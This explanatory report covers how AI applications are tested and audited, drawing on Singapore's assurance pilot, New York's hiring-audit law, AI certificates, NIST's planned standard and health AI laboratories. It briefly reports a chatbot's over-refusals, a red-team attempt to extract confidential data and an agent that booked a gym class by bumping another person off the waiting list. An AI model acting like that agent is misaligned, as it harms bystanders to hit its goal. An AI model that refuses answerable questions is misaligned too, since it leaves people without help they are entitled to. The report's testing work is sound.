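A company that uses AI, such as a bank or an airport, typically buys access to someone else's model, connects it to its own documents and software, and gives the result to staff or customers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's government testing institute, warns that a model with high scores on public leaderboards may still fail once a company has built an application around it. The same fault also takes different forms in different systems. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a shop's chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the shop's accounts might pay the wrong refund.

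Testing an application is in one way easier than testing a general-purpose model, because someone has already decided what the application is for. A tester can compare a shop chatbot's answers with the shop's refund policy and ask the managers which mistakes would harm the business most. But no public benchmark contains that policy, so someone has to write the test, and testers can learn little from the results about another shop's chatbot.

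The shop also has to choose a pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests that a company list the failures it won't accept at all, such as revealing one customer's address to another, and fix and retest every case that appears. For other faults, the company can compare the application with its previous version, similar products or a person doing the same job.

Buyers often want these tests for their own benefit. A shop loses money if its chatbot promises refunds it doesn't owe, so when it hires a tester, it has good reason to hire a strict one. That incentive weakens when the harm falls on someone else. An employer may never learn that its software rejected good applicants, and the applicants have no say in choosing the tester.

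### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing companies that used generative AI with outside testers. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. Twelve applications served a company's own staff, and five served customers or the public. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it.

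The companies worried most about accuracy, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and unsafe content. Their other priorities depended on the setting. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, feared offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered.

The testers used four methods, often in combination:

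| Method | What the tester does | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Asks a standard set of questions | AIDX checked a public health chatbot for unsafe content |
| Tailored test data | Writes questions for this application | Verify AI had a model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Simulation | Imitates many kinds of ordinary user, including unusual ones | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller to question the airport's chatbot |
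| Red-teaming | Attacks the application | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential information |

Benchmarks worked best for general risks such as toxic language. They could not show whether a chatbot had correctly read a company's own documents. AIDX concluded that fixed test sets miss the context of real applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). Most testers therefore needed new test questions and answers, and 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble getting suitable test data. Some also struggled with confidentiality rules, slow connections to the application or in-house experts' limited time.

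Human reviewers and AI models acting as judges each marked the answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests. An AI judge is much faster, but people have to check its marking and define exactly what it measures. For example, "faithful" could mean that the source supports the answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the source gives only a museum's opening hours and the chatbot adds that entry is free, the answer fails the first definition and passes the second.

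Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. At $200 an hour, 100 hours would cost $20,000, far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the simplest audit of a frontier developer. But most testers used only a few hundred test cases, too few to find rare faults.

In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI mistakenly writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. A test with 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of triggering such a failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A tester would need about 92,000 prompts for 99.99% confidence.

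The pilot is good evidence about how to test applications, but it doesn't show how many of the 17 were good enough to use, because IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results.

### Testing a hospital's summaries

One pair was Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, and SoftServe, a digital consultancy. The hospital had built an application that reads the reports written after a colonoscopy, including laboratory findings. It extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary.

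The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric, but wasn't sure that the scores matched a doctor's judgement. A general metric may give every fact equal weight, although one wrong polyp count can make a whole summary useless. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe replaced the single score with separate checks on about 100 anonymised reports:

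1. The hospital's specialists recorded the correct value of eight facts for each report, and a program compared the application's values with theirs.
2. The program compared the application's recommendation with the correct one.
3. SoftServe turned the guidelines into computer rules and checked whether each recommendation followed from the facts that the application had extracted.
4. Another check looked for contradictions, such as a report with no polyps of a certain type but a size for the largest one.

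The application sometimes made the right recommendation from the wrong facts. For example, the American guidelines normally advise a patient with a precancerous polyp of at least 10 millimetres to return after three years, so the recommendation would be the same whether the application counted two such polyps or three. A tester who checked only the recommendation would miss the counting error, which could change the advice for a patient whose polyps were all small. SoftServe's test rules also left out some unusual cases, so an apparent error by the application could have been an error in the test.

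The work took about 30 hours, and the accuracy figures are confidential. SoftServe thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones and suggested validating about 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 reports without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, and 1,000 without an error would lower it to about 0.3%. But specialists would have to label the extra reports by hand, and the hospital already struggled to get enough of their time.

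### From pilot to permanent programme

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report, but doesn't give the application regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The applications included software that matches people with jobs, an accounting program with AI agents, and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. In a test of a voice program that trains medical students, fixing one problem occasionally caused another, so testers need to repeat earlier tests after each fix.

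Agents need a different kind of test because they take actions as well as answer questions. In October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing them. It covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. A tester examines which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. In Australia, for instance, an agent booked the right gym class by removing someone else from the waiting list, and a test that checked only the booking would count this as a success.

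The Foundation also accredited its first five testing firms that month, all of which had taken part in the original pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* stresses that accreditation recognises testers' competence and doesn't guarantee that the systems they test are safe.

### New York's law on hiring software

Singapore's companies volunteered for testing, but New York City made audits compulsory in July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

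The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool advances 120 of 400 women (30%) and 200 of 500 men (40%). The women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.75 ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

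The ratio also measures very little. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1, since it would advance men and women at about the same rate, but would be useless for finding good workers. The law doesn't require auditors to look for bias against older or disabled applicants either.

An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which may hide a problem at one of them. Suppose nine other employers each have 400 female and 500 male applicants, and the tool advances 40% of each group. With the first employer included, the selection rate is 39% for women (1,560 of 4,000) and 40% for men. The combined ratio is 0.975, although the ratio at the first employer is still 0.75.

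*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers used the same software, one could avoid the audit by deciding that its managers gave the score less weight than the interview. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell whether an employer is exempt or hiding an audit.

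Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. A single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a published audit could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. Most employers rent the software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's system or training data.

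Companies still rarely disclosed audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a public audit.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software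 has screened them. The city has since promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

An audit requirement therefore has little effect if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies to them and nobody checks. The Illinois law on frontier developers avoids part of this problem by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which are much easier to verify than an employer's account of how managers use a score.

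### What a certificate covers

A company can show customers a certificate instead of publishing test results. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control its AI. A certifier reads documents, interviews staff and checks that the company assesses risks, sets objectives and corrects its failures. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

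A management-system certificate doesn't show that a particular product works. Suppose two vendors sell software that summarises patients' notes. One allows 1 serious error in 100 summaries and the other allows 5. If both vendors measure their errors, keep records and act when errors exceed their own limits, both could earn the certificate. A hospital would still have to test each product on its own patients' notes. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer should check that its scope includes the product they want.

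Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models attacked real organisations during hacking tests. The certifier's job was to assess the company's procedures, not to predict what a future model would do, so the attacks don't mean that it made a mistake.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. It builds on general rules that forbid certifiers from advising a client on setting up the management system they will assess. Accreditation bodies can use these requirements to judge whether a certifier is competent.

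AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a product. The AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced this standard in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. It combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of its agents. A certified company can seek insurance against losses its agents cause.

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to set demanding tests, which a certifier paid only by its clients may lack. But the insurer will care most about losses that lead to claims. A customer will probably complain if an AI sales agent promises a discount by mistake, but people from one district who get slightly worse offers may never find out, and the insurer may never have to pay. The company behind AIUC-1 also benefits commercially if more businesses adopt its standard, so buyers should ask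 to see the test results as well as the certificate.

Shared methods would make such results easier to compare. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard would help other testers reproduce a result.

### NIST's outline and its critics

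NIST's planned TEVV standard isn't ready for a certifier to use. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and accepted comments for the first full draft until 12 September, but it hadn't published that draft by July 2026. NIST intends to give the finished text to a private standards committee as a proposal for a voluntary standard (NIST, 2025) and doesn't expect to maintain it afterwards. That committee represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC group on AI, which could accept, change or reject the proposal.

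Even a finished standard would not set pass marks. NIST thinks testing methods are changing too fast for detailed instructions, so it plans a general framework to help testers choose an approach for each system.

Two business groups supported this choice in comment letters. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, praised NIST for not mandating particular methods. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, argued that voluntary standards led by industry can keep up with the technology and still hold companies accountable.

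Both groups nevertheless wanted more detail. They asked NIST to move adversarial testing from an appendix into the main text, add guidance on AI agents, recommend monitoring after release and create a scale for the severity of faults. They also wanted advice on checking where a model and its components come from, since a company that builds on someone else's model can inherit its weaknesses. TechNet also proposed a library from which companies could choose standard measures of qualities such as fairness and robustness.

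These requests are useful, and some would make testing more demanding. But if companies can choose their own measures, they can avoid the ones they do badly on. Neither letter asks NIST to define who is independent enough to test a product.

Professional evaluators put more weight on that gap. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, interviewed several of them for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* They weren't responding directly to the business groups, but they described what happens without firm standards. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said that nothing defines sufficient testing, that clients can't tell which testers are competent, and that results from different firms are hard to compare. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluation tools, said that she has to help every client define a good result. Patrick Sullivan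 of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained that people use "AI audit" for both a review of a company's governance and a test for biased outcomes.

All three work for firms that could gain customers from stronger standards. Chowdhury agrees with the business groups that a standard shouldn't prescribe exact tests. She wants it to set goals that every evaluation must meet, and Fathom calls for minimum technical criteria in fields such as health care and finance.

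A minimum reporting standard would be a sensible start. NIST could ask every tester to state the version tested, the number of trials, the number of failures and who paid for the testing. These requirements would still make sense after testing methods changed, and they would let buyers compare vendors without requiring a particular score.

### Assurance laboratories for health care

Hospitals have learned that a vendor's figures may not hold for their own patients. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan used data from about 38,000 hospital stays to test a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program is made by Epic, a hospital software company. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It also distinguished patients with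 sepsis from other patients noticeably less well than Epic's figures had suggested.

Few small hospitals could carry out such a study. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues therefore proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test products on data from varied groups of patients, publish the results and help hospitals monitor the products in use. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea and planned to certify laboratories.

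The main objection was that the testers could compete with the companies they tested. The coalition's early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft, and large health systems and technology companies develop their own medical AI. A start-up might have to show an unreleased product to a rival's laboratory, pay for the test and then depend on the result to win customers. Several Republican members of Congress raised this conflict of interest in 2024, and also worried that established companies would gain influence over regulation. Two of the proposal's co-authors were federal health officials.

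Under the coalition's draft rules, laboratories had to disclose conflicts of interest with developers to be certified. Disclosure would help a hospital decide how far to trust a result, but it wouldn't stop a rival from learning about the start-up's product or delaying its test. Barring laboratories from testing direct competitors' products would protect the start-up better, but it would also exclude some of the institutions with the most patient data and expertise.

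In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should repeatedly validate AI on their own patients instead of relying on a test done elsewhere. Shah also co-authored that article, and central and local testing can work together. A laboratory could design the test and weed out bad products, and each hospital could then run it on its own records.

The local part would still be slow for a small hospital. About 7% of the stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis, so a hospital with a similar rate would need records of roughly 1,400 stays to include 100 cases. If it admitted 2,000 patients a year, collecting those records would take more than eight months. It could save time by using old records if its patients and how it recorded their care had not changed much.
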